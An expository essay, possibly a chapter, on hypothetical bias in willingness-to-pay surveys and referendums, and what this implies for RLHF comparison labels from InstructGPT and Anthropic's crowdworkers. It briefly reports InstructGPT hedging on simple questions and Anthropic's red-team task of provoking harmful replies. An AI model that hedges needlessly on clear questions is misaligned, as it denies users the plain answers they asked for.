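A single vote at $10 can show only that too many people say yes. To measure how much they overstate what they would pay, in dollars or as a ratio, researchers need a range of prices or an amount from each person. List and Gallet (2001), in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, pooled 29 studies and concluded that people overstate their values by a factor of about 3 on average.

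Four years later, *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) reported a much smaller typical figure. The median ratio of hypothetical to real value was 1.35, though the mean was 2.60. The 83 ratios came from 28 studies, selected from 59 that had both kinds of value. In the selected studies, both values were amounts of money that people would pay, and researchers had used the same method to get each.

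A few very large ratios are enough to produce such a gap. For example, four studies with ratios of 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 8 have a median of 1.35 and a mean of 2.9, although three of the four found an overstatement of 50 percent or less. The data of Murphy and colleagues are skewed in the same way. Their ten highest ratios, which go up to 25, average 10.3, and the other 73 average 1.54, so ten observations make up almost half of the sum of all the ratios.

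An economist designing a new survey should therefore expect people to overstate what they would pay by closer to a third than a factor of three. She can't rule out a much larger overstatement, because Murphy and colleagues found no pattern that would have predicted the extreme cases.

A larger collection shows the same gap between mean and median. Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2019), in *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, gathered 462 ratios of hypothetical to real payments from 87 studies. The mean was 2.11, which they summarize as overstatement by a factor of two, but the median was 1.41. About nine in ten ratios were below 4.

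For consumer goods, the gap seems to be smaller. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) combined 77 studies and found an average bias of 21 percent. The bias was larger for expensive products and for specialty goods. Shoppers have usually bought something similar before, which may help them predict what they would pay.

Researchers agree less about what causes the bias. List and Gallet found less of it for private goods than for public ones, but a later analysis by Foster and Burrows found the opposite, and Atozou and colleagues found no significant overall difference. List and Gallet also reported more bias when people said what they would accept to give something up than when they said what they would pay. Murphy and colleagues traced that result to two extreme values from one study. That study had used an open question for the hypothetical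 amounts and an auction for the real ones, so some of the apparent bias may have come from the change of method.

Murphy and colleagues found that the size of the stated amount was the best predictor of bias. Their simplest model predicts a ratio of stated to real payments of 1.84 when the stated amount is $7.18, the median in their data, and 2.59 when it is $26.55, the mean. Part of this relationship is probably arithmetic, because a study that happens to recruit people who exaggerate will have both a higher stated amount and a higher ratio.

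These disagreements are hard to resolve because each study differs from the others in several ways at once. In Murphy and colleagues' data, for instance, nearly all the students answered in groups, so nobody can tell whether being a student or sitting in a classroom raised their answers. Murphy and colleagues also point out that no theory of hypothetical bias tells researchers which differences to control for.

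### Corrections

A certainty correction is one of the main alternatives to a warning. After a respondent says yes, the interviewer asks how sure she is, and the analyst counts an unsure yes as a no. Suppose 50 of 100 people say they would pay $20, then rate their certainty from 1 to 10. Of those 50, 25 give a rating of 8 or higher, including 10 who give a rating of 10. Support is 50 percent if the analyst counts every yes, 25 percent if he requires a rating of at least 8, and 10 percent if he requires a 10.

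Koford, in *What Differences Do Certainty and Cheap Talk Make*, found that correcting for respondents' certainty reduced estimated willingness to pay to between a quarter and a third of the original estimate. If the original estimate was too high by the typical 40 percent or so, the corrected one would be well below what people would really pay.

Atozou and colleagues estimate that, other things equal, a certainty correction lowers the ratio by about 47 percent and a warning lowers it by about 25 percent. A ratio of 2 would therefore fall to about 1.1 with a certainty correction and about 1.5 with a warning. They caution that the design of certainty corrections is sometimes subjective. An analyst who already knows the real payments can choose the certainty cutoff that matches them, but an ordinary survey has no real payments for comparison.

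*Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2019) analyzed 67 studies and found that warnings reduce stated values by about 20 percent on average. That could nearly correct a typical study, in which people who would pay $10 say $14, because they would now say $11.20. But people who would pay $10 and say $30 would still say $24. Warnings do work better when the original bias is larger. This counts somewhat against the idea that people simply obey the hint, because then a warning should lower honest answers about as much as exaggerated ones.

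What counts as a warning also varies between studies. Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga (2025), in *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice experiments*, reviewed 172 articles and found that only a minority made their script available. A warning that failed in one study may have had little in common with one that worked in another.

There is good evidence that corrections lower stated amounts. Murphy and colleagues examined nine studies that measured bias with and without a correction, and the mean ratio of stated to real payments was lower with the correction in all nine. The median ratio fell from 2.66 to 1.18. But the biases in these studies were unusually large to begin with, which left more room for improvement. It is less clear that corrections make individual answers more accurate. Lowering everyone's answer by 20 percent would improve an inflated average, but it would make honest people's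 answers less accurate.

### Choosing between options

Comparison labels are choices, so the most relevant evidence comes from studies in which people chose between options instead of naming an amount. Economists call these studies choice experiments, and the survey about imaginary cars is one. If the options have prices, the analyst can work out how much each feature is worth to respondents.

The evidence on whether choice experiments reduce hypothetical bias is mixed. Murphy and colleagues found less bias in choice-based formats, but they grouped choices between products with yes/no votes and lists of amounts. *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) covered 131 studies and linked choice experiments in particular to less bias. It also found that auctions offered little improvement over a simple vote, contrary to common belief. For consumer goods, Schmidt and Bijmolt found that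 indirect methods, which infer a price from people's choices or rankings, overstated real willingness to pay by more than direct questions did.

Even a reliable figure for average overstatement would not show whether people's hypothetical answers rank the options correctly. A shopper might say she would pay $12 for a bag of fair-trade coffee and $9 for an ordinary bag. If she would really pay $8 and $6, she has overstated both by half but still prefers the fair-trade coffee. If she would really pay $8 and $9, she has overstated only the fair-trade coffee, and at equal prices she would buy the ordinary bag. Her total overstatement is smaller in the second case, 24 percent instead of 50, but her hypothetical answers rank the two bags in the wrong order.

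Some researchers have recently found no significant average difference between hypothetical and real choices. In one study, people choosing between safer and riskier lotteries took the safe option about equally often whether or not the money was real. Others found the same for choices between money now and money later. In *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects*, Fitzgerald (2024) argues that such results don't justify dropping real payments from experiments that compare two conditions. Hypothetical stakes could raise answers in one condition and lower them in the other, and these errors could cancel out in the overall average. He reanalyzed three experiments that varied both the stakes and some other condition. In some cases, hypothetical stakes moved the average answer in one direction and the difference between conditions in the other.

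Real stakes may also make people more careful. Fitzgerald cites a 1993 review by Vernon Smith and James Walker that covered 31 studies. In nearly all of them, people's choices varied less around the theoretical prediction when the money was real. Fitzgerald warns that such studies usually don't report how precisely they measured the change, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

### What carries over to comparison labels

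The correction factors from these experiments do not apply to comparison labels. The ratios measure how far people overstate a payment, and a labeler who picks between two outputs pays for neither. Suppose 75 percent of labelers pick A and 25 percent pick B. Dividing both shares by the median ratio of 1.35 gives 56 and 19 percent, which leaves about a quarter of the labelers unaccounted for. If a labeler overrated both outputs by the same amount, no correction would be needed, because the reward model uses only the difference between the two outputs' scores.

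Some causes of hypothetical bias could still affect labels. This is an inference, since the participants in these experiments were voters and shoppers rather than labelers.

One such cause is the wish to look good or to think well of oneself. A yes vote for the rainforest let participants feel generous without paying anything, even with a secret ballot. A labeler, whose employer can see her picks, might choose a balanced answer with a reminder to see a doctor because she thinks a responsible person should prefer it, even if she would rather read the blunt one. Like the shopper's exaggeration about fair-trade coffee, this would favor one option over the other, so it would not cancel out.

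Low effort is another possible cause, and its effect depends on how careless people choose. Suppose careful labelers pick A 75 percent of the time, which gives a gap of 1.10 between the reward model's scores for A and B. If a third of all picks are coin flips instead, A's share falls to 67 percent and the gap to 0.69, so A still ranks first. If that third always goes to the longer answer and B is longer, A's share falls to 50 percent and the gap disappears.

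Participants in the hypothetical votes may have forgotten their budgets and ignored what else $10 could buy. The parallel with labeling is looser because a labeler has no money at stake. However, someone else may have to spend time reading the answer she picks. She is paid for her reading time, so she could prefer extra detail that a busy reader would find a nuisance.

Developers could borrow the design of these experiments, though the numbers may not carry over. One group would choose between two answers to a stranger's question. A similar group would choose between two answers to their own questions, and would receive only the answer they chose to work from. The difference between the groups' choices would show how much having to use the answer matters. Developers would need to repeat the test for each kind of request, because the bias can vary widely even within one experiment. In Cummings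 and Osborne's votes, it was 19 points for the rainforest and absent for the path.

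## Field votes in which survey answers could change the outcome

In the hypothetical votes that Ronald Cummings and Laura Osborne Taylor organized, participants knew that nobody would collect their $10, whichever way they voted. When people answer a government survey, however, officials may act on what they say. Richard Carson, who helped lead the Alaska study, and fellow economist Theodore Groves argue in *Incentive and information properties of preference questions* (2011) that votes with nothing at stake are "completely useless" as evidence about such surveys.

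Carson and Groves think economists have drawn the line between stated and revealed preferences in the wrong place. They would count a survey answer as a revealed preference if the respondent thinks it may influence a decision and cares about that decision. A question that meets both conditions is consequential, and answering it is an act with incentives, like voting or buying. If either condition fails, every answer leaves her equally well off, and economic theory doesn't predict which one she will give.

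People may answer dishonestly even when their answers can influence a decision, because they may gain by exaggerating. Economists therefore have to work out when answering honestly is in a respondent's interest.

### The gain from a yes vote

Suppose a survey describes a program that would cost each household t dollars and is worth v dollars to one respondent. Let p be the chance that officials use the survey at all. If they do use it, one more yes raises the chance that the program goes ahead by d. The respondent gains v − t if the program goes ahead, which may be a negative number, and nothing if it doesn't. Saying yes instead of no raises the chance of the program by p × d, so her expected gain from saying yes is

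p × d × (v − t)

If v is $60, t is $40 and d is 0.001, a yes is worth one cent to her when p is 0.5 and two hundredths of a cent when p is 0.01. Both amounts are positive, so she does best to say yes. A neighbor who values the program at $30 would lose half a cent by saying yes in the first case and a hundredth of a cent in the second, so he does best to say no. As long as p is above zero, changing it affects the size of the gain or loss but not its sign. When p is zero, neither of them gains or loses anything by saying yes, so neither has a reason to prefer one answer to the other.

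Neither of them needs to guess how other people will vote, because other votes affect only d. Under majority rule, for example, one vote changes the result only if the others are evenly split. Otherwise, an honest vote does the voter no harm. *Truth in Consequentiality* (Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau, 2012) gives a short formal proof that honesty is the best strategy whatever others do, with one exception. A respondent who is certain that the others already form a majority believes that d is zero, so she has no incentive to be honest. The derivation above assumes that people weigh gains by their probabilities, an assumption that Carson, Groves and List relax in *Consequentiality*.

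The result depends on several conditions:

- The respondent cares about the program or its cost.
- The authorities can make everyone pay if the program goes ahead.
- The survey asks for one yes or no on one program, and officials would carry out that program at the stated cost.
- Extra yes votes never make the program less likely, and sometimes make it more likely.
- The answer doesn't affect any other offer that the respondent might receive.

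### When honesty stops paying

Surveys about donations fail the condition on payment. Suppose a charity asks people whether they would give $40 to restore a marsh. Saying yes makes the charity more likely to launch an appeal, but doesn't oblige anyone to give. Someone who values the marsh at $5 therefore does best to say yes now and give nothing later, in the hope that others will pay. The survey will overstate what the marsh is worth to people and the donations will understate it, so the gap between them doesn't show how wrong the survey was. Carson and Groves see a similar incentive in surveys about new products, since a shopper who says she would buy one makes it more likely to reach the stores, where she is still free not to buy it.

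The prospect of another offer can also make people say no to something they want. A voter might prefer a large increase in school funding to none, but like a smaller increase even better. If she expects the school district to propose a smaller increase if the large one fails, she should vote against the large one.

Adding a third option can give people a reason not to choose their favorite. Suppose a town must choose between a riverside path, a wider road and no change, and a resident most wants the path and least wants the road. If she thinks few people will choose the path and the road might win, she does best to choose no change. An analyst who took her answer at face value would wrongly conclude that she preferred no change to the path.

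Carson and Groves use the same reasoning to criticize warnings about hypothetical bias. If answering honestly is already in a respondent's interest, telling her that other people say yes too easily gives her no reason to change her answer. She might change it anyway because she takes the warning as a hint about the program, such as that earlier buyers regretted their choice. In a 2005 study that Carson and Groves cite, Bulte and colleagues found that average values were about the same whether the survey gave a warning or emphasized its influence, while very hypothetical questions tended to produce higher values.

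### A vote on ticket stubs

The theory predicts that support should stay the same as the chance that a vote counts falls from 100 percent to 20 percent, but may change abruptly at zero. *Probabilistic Influence and Supplemental Benefits* (Carson, Groves and colleagues, 2004) tested this with 406 visitors to a sports card show in Tucson, Arizona. Each group voted on whether all its members should pay $10 and receive a ticket stub from the 1996 baseball game at which Cal Ripken Jr. set a world record for consecutive games played. Only one participant had ever seen such a stub.

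In some sessions, everyone had to pay if a majority voted yes. In others, if a majority voted yes, the roll of a ten-sided die decided whether the vote was binding. If it wasn't, participants usually paid nothing and got nothing, but in two versions of the experiment they got the stubs free.

| Chance that a majority vote was binding | If the vote was not binding | Yes votes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Does not apply | 44 of 96 (46%) |
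| 80% | No stubs | 19 of 46 (41%) |
| 50% | No stubs | 25 of 52 (48%) |
| 20% | No stubs | 22 of 50 (44%) |
| 0% | No stubs | 35 of 58 (60%) |
| 80% | Free stubs | 32 of 55 (58%) |
| 20% | Free stubs | 35 of 49 (71%) |

Without free stubs, support was 60 percent in the hypothetical vote and between 41 and 48 percent, with no trend, in the votes that could count. The difference was statistically significant.

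The free stubs gave people a reason to vote yes even if they wouldn't pay $10. If a majority voted yes, everyone would get a stub but would pay the $10 only with probability p, so the gain from a yes vote was d × (v − p × $10). Anyone who valued the stub at more than $8 should therefore have voted yes when the chance of having to pay was 80 percent, and anyone who valued it at more than $2 should have voted yes when the chance was 20 percent. Support was higher when the chance of having to pay was lower, as the theory predicts. These participants were apparently willing to vote strategically when they stood to gain, which makes it harder to argue that people tell the truth in any vote.

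The groups were small, though. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in support between the votes with a 20 percent and a 100 percent chance of counting runs from about −19 to +15 points. The data therefore can't rule out a gap about as large as the one between the hypothetical vote and the other votes.

A similar experiment by Craig Landry and John List gives clearer results. Poe and Vossler (2012), in *Consequentiality and contingent values*, report that at a price of $5, 33 percent voted yes when the vote was binding, 32 percent when a coin toss would decide whether it was binding, and 84 percent when it was hypothetical. At $10, the figures were 19, 20 and 75 percent. At both prices, a 50 percent chance that the vote would be binding removed a gap of more than 50 points between hypothetical and binding votes.

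In a 1998 experiment, by contrast, Cummings and Taylor found that support varied with the chance that a vote would count. Carson and colleagues suggest that the participants, who were voting in Atlanta on a guide to polluted wells in New Mexico, may have expected someone else to pay for the guide if they didn't. That would break the condition about other offers, and the results do resemble the pattern with free stubs. But Carson and colleagues proposed this explanation after the experiment, and nobody seems to have asked the participants what they expected.

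Officials also rarely tell respondents the odds that a survey will count. Christian Vossler and Mary Evans asked students to vote on paying for a recycling container on campus. To come closer to an ordinary survey, they told one group only that they would treat the votes as advice and that more yes votes would make the container more likely. This group's willingness to pay was not statistically different from that of a group whose vote was binding. Willingness to pay was roughly twice as high in a hypothetical vote.

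### Rows of trees in Quebec

Choice experiments ask each person several questions, so they need stricter conditions. At most one project may go ahead, and each vote must affect only the project it is about. Otherwise a respondent might reject a good project to improve the chances of a better one later in the questionnaire.

Vossler and colleagues ran such an experiment in Quebec City in 2009. Their 220 participants voted on 12 proposals to plant trees on farmland, either beside a stream or as a windbreak along a road. The plantings differed in length and number of rows, and the cost to each person ranged from C$10 to C$75.

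Three groups faced a real chance of having to pay. In one, the researchers rolled a die to pick one of the 12 proposals, then used more dice to draw a number from 0 to 99. If the percentage of yes votes was at least as high as that number, everyone paid and the trees were planted, so each yes vote raised the proposal's chance of passing. Another group used an equivalent lottery with poker chips, and a third didn't learn the rule until after voting. The three groups' estimated values were statistically indistinguishable, although the answers varied more when the rule was less clear. The experiment led to three real plantings, each a kilometer long.

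A fourth group was told only that a government agency would see the results. Its members valued a three-row, 600-meter windbreak at C$59.63 on average, 32 percent more than the C$45.05 average in the group with the dice.

After the vote, the researchers asked participants how strongly they thought public authorities would take their choices into account, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 6 ("very strongly"). In the fourth group, estimated values matched those in the paying groups only for people who answered about 4 ("moderately") or higher. When the researchers dropped everyone who answered 3 or lower, they could no longer detect a difference between stated and real values.

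This only partially supports the theory. Just 30 of the 55 people in the fourth group thought they had at least moderate influence, and a sample that small could easily hide a real difference. The cutoff also doesn't match the formula, which implies that even a very weak chance of influence should be enough. Only one person in the group saw no chance at all, yet the 24 who saw a weak or very weak chance seem to have been responsible for much of the overstatement. They may have taken "weakly" as a polite no, or they may have needed more than a tiny chance before they thought about the cost.

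The survey didn't explain how the government would collect the money for any later planting program, which may have weakened the incentive to answer honestly. But only one person in the fourth group reported changing a vote because of how others might vote. Vossler and colleagues suspect that the questions were too complicated, and the link to policy too vague, for people to find a useful strategy.

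### Surveys checked against real referendums

In North Scituate, Rhode Island, a village committee surveyed residents to find out whether they would support a public water supply, and it went ahead with a referendum partly because of the answers. Johnston (2006), in *Is hypothetical bias universal?*, compared the survey answers with the votes. At the referendum price of $250 per household per quarter, 48.4 percent of survey answers were yes, compared with 45.7 percent of referendum votes. The difference was well within the range of chance.

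Residents had good reason to take the survey seriously because it concerned their own water, the committee wanted the answers, and the questionnaire mentioned that a public vote might follow. Johnston got this close match without adjusting anyone's answers. Other comparisons have required more judgment. In Corvallis, Oregon, a survey about buying open space closely matched the later referendum only if the analysts counted "undecided" as no, according to *Externally validating contingent valuation*.

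A referendum in Middleborough, Massachusetts, in November 2010 also let researchers examine what respondents believed. The town voted on raising property taxes to pay for conservation, recreation and other local projects. For *The role of consequentiality in the external validation of stated preference methods*, Vossler and Watson surveyed registered voters before the referendum, many of them before the press had mentioned it, and later checked who had voted.

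| | Number of people | Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Referendum | 8,166 | 53.5% |
| All survey respondents | 478 | 50.7% |
| Respondents who thought the survey might have some influence | 370 | 57.4% |
| Respondents who thought it would have none | 91 | 25.6% |

Vossler and Watson conclude that analysts should take account of whether respondents believe their answers matter. In three of the town's six precincts, support was significantly lower in the full survey than in the referendum. When they included only respondents who thought their answers might have some influence, the survey and the referendum did not differ significantly in any precinct.

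For the town as a whole, however, leaving out the doubters made the survey match the referendum slightly less well. The full sample was 2.8 points below the referendum result, and the sample without the doubters was 3.9 points above it. The 53.5 percent result includes the doubters' votes. If they opposed the tax as firmly in the voting booth as they did in the survey, the full sample was the right one to compare, but nobody can check how they voted because the ballot was secret.

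Their opposition may also have caused their doubts. A resident who dislikes the tax and distrusts the town government might say both that she would vote no and that officials will ignore her. In that case her answer about influence does not explain her vote, and removing people like her just removes opponents. The same concern applies to the Quebec results, though Vossler and colleagues tested for this problem and found no sign of it. Zawojska and Krawczyk (2026), in *Choice-matching for incentive-compatible elicitation of stated preferences*, list it as one of the main difficulties with the approach. They add that researchers have no objective measure of such beliefs, and that survey texts sometimes fail to convince people that their answers matter.

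Doubters were less generous than other respondents in Middleborough and more generous in Quebec. Hypothetical votes do not always err in the same direction either. Ehmke, Lusk and List, in *Is Hypothetical Bias a Universal Phenomenon?*, compared real and hypothetical votes in China, France, Indiana, Kansas and Niger, and found that people in Niger said they would pay significantly less than they really would. These results are consistent with Carson and Groves's claim that theory predicts nothing about answers that have no consequences. But they give the theory little support, because any result would have been consistent with it. Evidence for the theory has to come from votes that could change the outcome.

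### Can a fraction of a cent make people honest?

The formula shows which answer benefits the respondent, but the reward in the example was a cent or less. The time it takes to read the question carefully is worth more than that, so a rational respondent could still answer without thinking.

Laboratory experiments suggest how large the stakes need to be. In four studies that Poe and Vossler review, the "good" on offer was a sum of money, so the researchers knew what it was worth to each participant. Of 603 votes, 92 percent were in the participant's own interest. Most of the mistakes came when the sum was close to the cost, and one research team suggested that people might not notice gains or losses below $1. Students in Northern Ireland, however, often voted against their own interest even when $2 was at stake.

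These participants also had only some chance of deciding the result, so the expected gain from a correct vote was smaller than the sums of money suggest. Most of them voted correctly anyway. They may have compared the value with the cost and ignored the odds, out of a habit of voting for whatever they prefer. That would be encouraging for surveys, but the votes would be honest for a different reason than the one in the theory.

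Carson and colleagues looked for signs of carelessness in the Tucson votes. Votes were no more erratic when they had a 20 percent chance of counting than when they were certain to count, but they were much more erratic when the vote was hypothetical. However, the experiment tested only small values of p, the chance that the vote counts, and not small values of d, the chance that one vote decides the result. In a room of 51 people, where each of the others is equally likely to vote yes or no, d is about 11 percent. If the stub is worth $5 more to a voter than it costs, a yes vote is worth about 11 cents even when p is 0.2, which is 11 times as much as in the survey example with p at 0.5.

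The difference matters if people enjoy saying yes. Suppose saying yes gives them a cent's worth of satisfaction. The neighbor who values the program at $30 would lose only half a cent by voting for it at a cost of $40, so she is better off saying yes. In the room of 51, a person who values the stub at $5 less than its price would lose about 11 cents, so the cent's worth of satisfaction would not change her vote. A theory that works for a group in Tucson could therefore fail in a national survey, where each answer has much less influence.

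Economists can look for such motives by changing the chance that a decision takes effect. *Social preferences or sacred values?* (Chen and Schonger, 2022) uses this to distinguish people who care only about results from people who also care about the act itself. Someone who cares only about results should make the same choice as the chance falls. If her choice changes, she may value the act itself, or she may be thinking less carefully.

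Zawojska and Krawczyk cite 2022 work by David Comerford and Leonhard Lades, which suggests that people convinced that their answers matter may also feel responsible for what happens to others, for example because a yes could impose a tax on everyone. A respondent who wants the program for herself might then vote no to spare poorer neighbors, and one who will never use it might vote yes for those neighbors' sake. Both votes would be honest, but neither would show whether the program would improve the respondent's own life.

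### Paying for honesty without influence

Zawojska and Krawczyk tested choice-matching, which gives people a reason to answer honestly even if they think the survey will change nothing. The method comes from a 2019 paper by Cvitanić and colleagues. In one version, a researcher asks people what they would pay for something she can't sell, such as a public program, and then what they would pay for a good she can sell. At the sale, she may replace a respondent's answer about the good with that of someone who gave a similar figure for the program.

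This rewards honesty only if the two values are correlated. Suppose people who would pay a lot for solar power would also pay a lot for a solar lamp. A respondent who exaggerates how much she wants solar power will be matched with enthusiasts, and she may have to buy a lamp at a price only an enthusiast would accept. She does better by giving her true figure for solar power, which matches her with people like herself.

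Zawojska and Krawczyk used a similar procedure, choice-matching, in an online survey about solar panels for stations, parks and other public places in Warsaw. They asked people for the most extra tax they would pay each year for five years, and compared the answers with those from an ordinary version. People stated significantly higher amounts under choice-matching. If people usually exaggerate in such surveys, an incentive to be honest should have lowered the amounts. But people who expect to be charged whatever they say in an open question have a reason to name a low figure, and choice-matching may have offset it. There was no real vote on the panels to check the answers against, so the higher amounts could equally be a side effect of a complicated procedure.

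## The paid comparisons that trained InstructGPT

The contractors who compared outputs for the AI company OpenAI had less at stake than the residents of Middleborough, who voted on their own taxes, or the participants in Quebec City, who voted on trees they might have to pay for. Most of the requests the contractors worked on came from strangers.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used these comparisons to turn GPT-3, a model that continued whatever text it received, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. InstructGPT is long out of date, but the paper explains who the labelers were, what OpenAI told them to do and how often they agreed.

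### Screening, instructions and ranking

OpenAI found about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing website, and Scale AI, a data company. Candidates took a test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked several outputs for the same prompt and wrote replies to delicate requests. The researchers also flagged and ranked the texts and looked for candidates who agreed with them at least 75 percent of the time, though this cutoff was flexible. They also asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about.

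Customers who had tried earlier versions of the model wrote 26,584 of the 33,207 prompts in the reward model's training data, and labelers wrote the rest. For each prompt, a labeler read between four and nine outputs and ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of four gives six comparison labels, and a ranking of nine gives 36. Those 36 labels contain less information than 36 separate choices would, because a labeler who puts A above B and B above C has automatically put A above C. Her labels for one prompt can't contradict each other, so passing a consistency test like Samuelson's wouldn't be evidence that her preferences are consistent.

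The researchers asked labelers to work out what the person who wrote each prompt wanted, and to skip prompts that were too unclear. They told labelers to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first when later evaluating the finished models. For borderline cases in the evaluation, they suggested that labelers ask themselves "which output would you rather receive" from an assistant who was trying to help with the task. Labelers who were unsure could consult the researchers in a shared chat room.

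Two labelers who compared the same pair of outputs agreed 72.6 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent. This figure is hard to interpret because very different patterns of disagreement could produce it. Labelers would agree about 73 percent of the time if they were unanimous about 45 percent of pairs and evenly split on the rest, so that more than half of the labels were a matter of taste or chance. They would also agree about 73 percent of the time if every pair split them 84 to 16, so that each pair had a clear favorite and a steady minority against it. The training data can't show which is closer to the truth, because OpenAI usually paid only one person to label each comparison.

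A second group of labelers, who had not taken the screening test and produced no training data, agreed with each other 77.3 percent of the time, slightly more often than the first group. Screening therefore doesn't seem to explain the agreement. The second group also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. With the largest models, labelers chose InstructGPT's output 85 percent of the time.

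That is good evidence that the training gave labelers what they were looking for. It is weaker evidence about what customers wanted, because contractors made the comparisons, not the customers who wrote the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeler could misread what a customer wanted and couldn't see where an answer would be used. They add that some customers might want a model that keeps people on a website as long as possible, which isn't necessarily what those people want.

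### Anthropic's crowdworkers

OpenAI's competitor Anthropic gave its labelers more freedom. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recruited workers through Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers talked with the model about anything they liked. At every turn they saw two replies, picked the more "helpful and honest" one and continued the conversation with it. The researchers did not define helpfulness or harmlessness, and mostly let workers "interpret these concepts as they see fit".

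Bai and colleagues also didn't select workers for agreement. They reviewed the roughly 20 workers who had produced about 80 percent of the data and kept those whose conversations were varied and sophisticated. When the researchers later labeled about 320 comparisons themselves, they agreed with the workers only about 63 percent of the time, a rate they called poor. This figure is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 72.6 percent, which measures agreement among labelers.

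Some of the workers' picks were plainly mistaken. The researchers had told the workers that "lying isn't helpful", yet the workers often preferred replies with web addresses that did not work. Someone who needed the page would have clicked the link and found that it was broken.

Anthropic reduced the role of human labels in *Constitutional AI* (2022), which kept human comparisons for helpfulness but used a model to judge harmlessness. A model can apply principles written by people to compare outputs far more cheaply than a person can. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, still describes RLHF as the dominant way to fit a language model to human goals after its initial training, and calls feedback from AI models a major new trend. Human comparisons therefore remain important, but developers often combine them with labels from models.

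### Three readings of a pick

A comparison label could be a revealed preference, a stated preference or a judgment. It could be called a revealed preference because the labeler chose one output over another. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces the mathematics of RLHF to rational choice theory, in which people's choices show what they prefer. But unlike a shopper, an OpenAI labeler who ranked two versions of a difficult email was paid for the work and didn't receive the version she ranked higher.

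Anthropic's workers were more like the shopper, because the conversation continued from the reply they picked. If a worker really wanted help planning a holiday, her pick determined what advice she got next. But she might have made up the holiday to fill a paid session.

Anthropic's other task is a better test of this reading. The researchers asked some workers to provoke the model into harmful behavior, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and to pick the *more* harmful reply at each turn. These workers also had to continue with the reply they picked, but their choices show that they followed instructions, not that they liked toxic replies. Reward models trained mainly on one of the two tasks did much worse than chance at predicting choices on the other.

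Ouyang and colleagues call their labels "stated preferences", mostly those of labelers and researchers, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the same term for direct comparisons. The term fits in that the labeler doesn't receive the answer she picks. However, a survey respondent who states a preference says what she wants herself, while OpenAI asked labelers what someone else wanted. OpenAI suggested that labelers imagine receiving the answer themselves only in borderline cases.

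The change in OpenAI's instructions also counts against this reading. Suppose a customer asks for a persuasive fundraising letter. One output is moving but includes an invented statistic, and the other is accurate but dull. A labeler who follows her instructions might rank the moving letter first when labeling training data and the accurate one first in the final evaluation, even though her own taste in letters hasn't changed.

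The reversal makes sense if the label is a judgment, because the labeler is reporting which output better meets a standard, and the standard has changed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe RLHF labels as judgments of "goodness-of-a-kind", such as how well a response follows an instruction, and distinguish these from judgments about what is good for the user as a whole. A labeler can judge a response better by the standard without wanting it, just as a dog show judge can give first prize to a poodle without wanting to own one.

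The screening test fits this reading too. A company has reason to turn away people who disagree with its staff if it wants them to apply its standard, but not if it wants to know what shoppers like. One of InstructGPT's faults may be further evidence. The model often hedged on simple questions with clear answers, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows. They did not test this by changing the instruction.

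OpenAI's labels are generally best described as judgments, but some of them probably aren't. Suppose two outputs are equally accurate and differ only in tone. The instructions don't settle which is better, so the labeler has to guess what the customer would like or use her own taste. If she uses her own taste, her label is close to a stated preference. The developer stores it in the same form as a label that records a factual error, so nobody can tell them apart afterwards.

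### Whose standard the labeler applies

Even a labeler who wants to judge well may not know whose standard to use. Coyne, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, distinguishes three roles for labelers. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider, provide evidence the designers lack, or have some authority to decide how the model should behave.

Suppose seven of ten labelers say that a joke is too offensive for a model to tell. If the labelers' role is extension, the designers can overrule them, because the labels were only meant to predict what the designers would say. If the labels are evidence about what the community finds offensive, the designers have learned that about 70 percent of people might object, and their own reaction to the joke is irrelevant. If the labelers have authority, their labels count as votes, and the designers have a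 reason to respect the result even if they think it is wrong.

Each role calls for a different way of hiring and checking labelers:

| Role of the labelers | Whom to hire | How to check their work | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Compare it with the designers' own answers | As error, so a majority is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Measure how often labelers agree | As error, so a majority is usually enough |
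| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Don't require agreement with designers or each other | As part of the finding, so keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Don't require agreement with designers or each other | As a question of fairness, with majority rule as a starting point |

Coyne reads InstructGPT as a case of extension. OpenAI selected labelers who agreed with its researchers, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. But this is only the second of their four caveats. The others concern the labelers' preferences, the customers whose prompts made up most of the data, and the many people those customers do not represent. OpenAI also asked candidates which groups they could judge sensitive speech about, which suggests it wanted more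 than copies of its researchers. Coyne calls this a minor inconsistency.

Coyne thinks Anthropic's project treated labels as evidence. Bai and colleagues hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for the lack of checking. But the crowd was small, and each worker judged replies in her own conversation, so no group voted on the same pair. Any averaging happened inside the reward model, which had to treat different conversations as if they were similar.

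Coyne warns against mixing roles carelessly. A company that recruits a representative panel and then dismisses the members who disagree with its staff no longer has a representative panel. If it then tells the public that ordinary people decided how the model behaves, it shifts responsibility onto people who had little control. Vague instructions cause the same problem less visibly. When OpenAI told labelers to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", some may have applied what they took to be company policy, others their own views, and others their idea of what most people think. Coyne suggests this confusion may partly explain why labelers often disagree.

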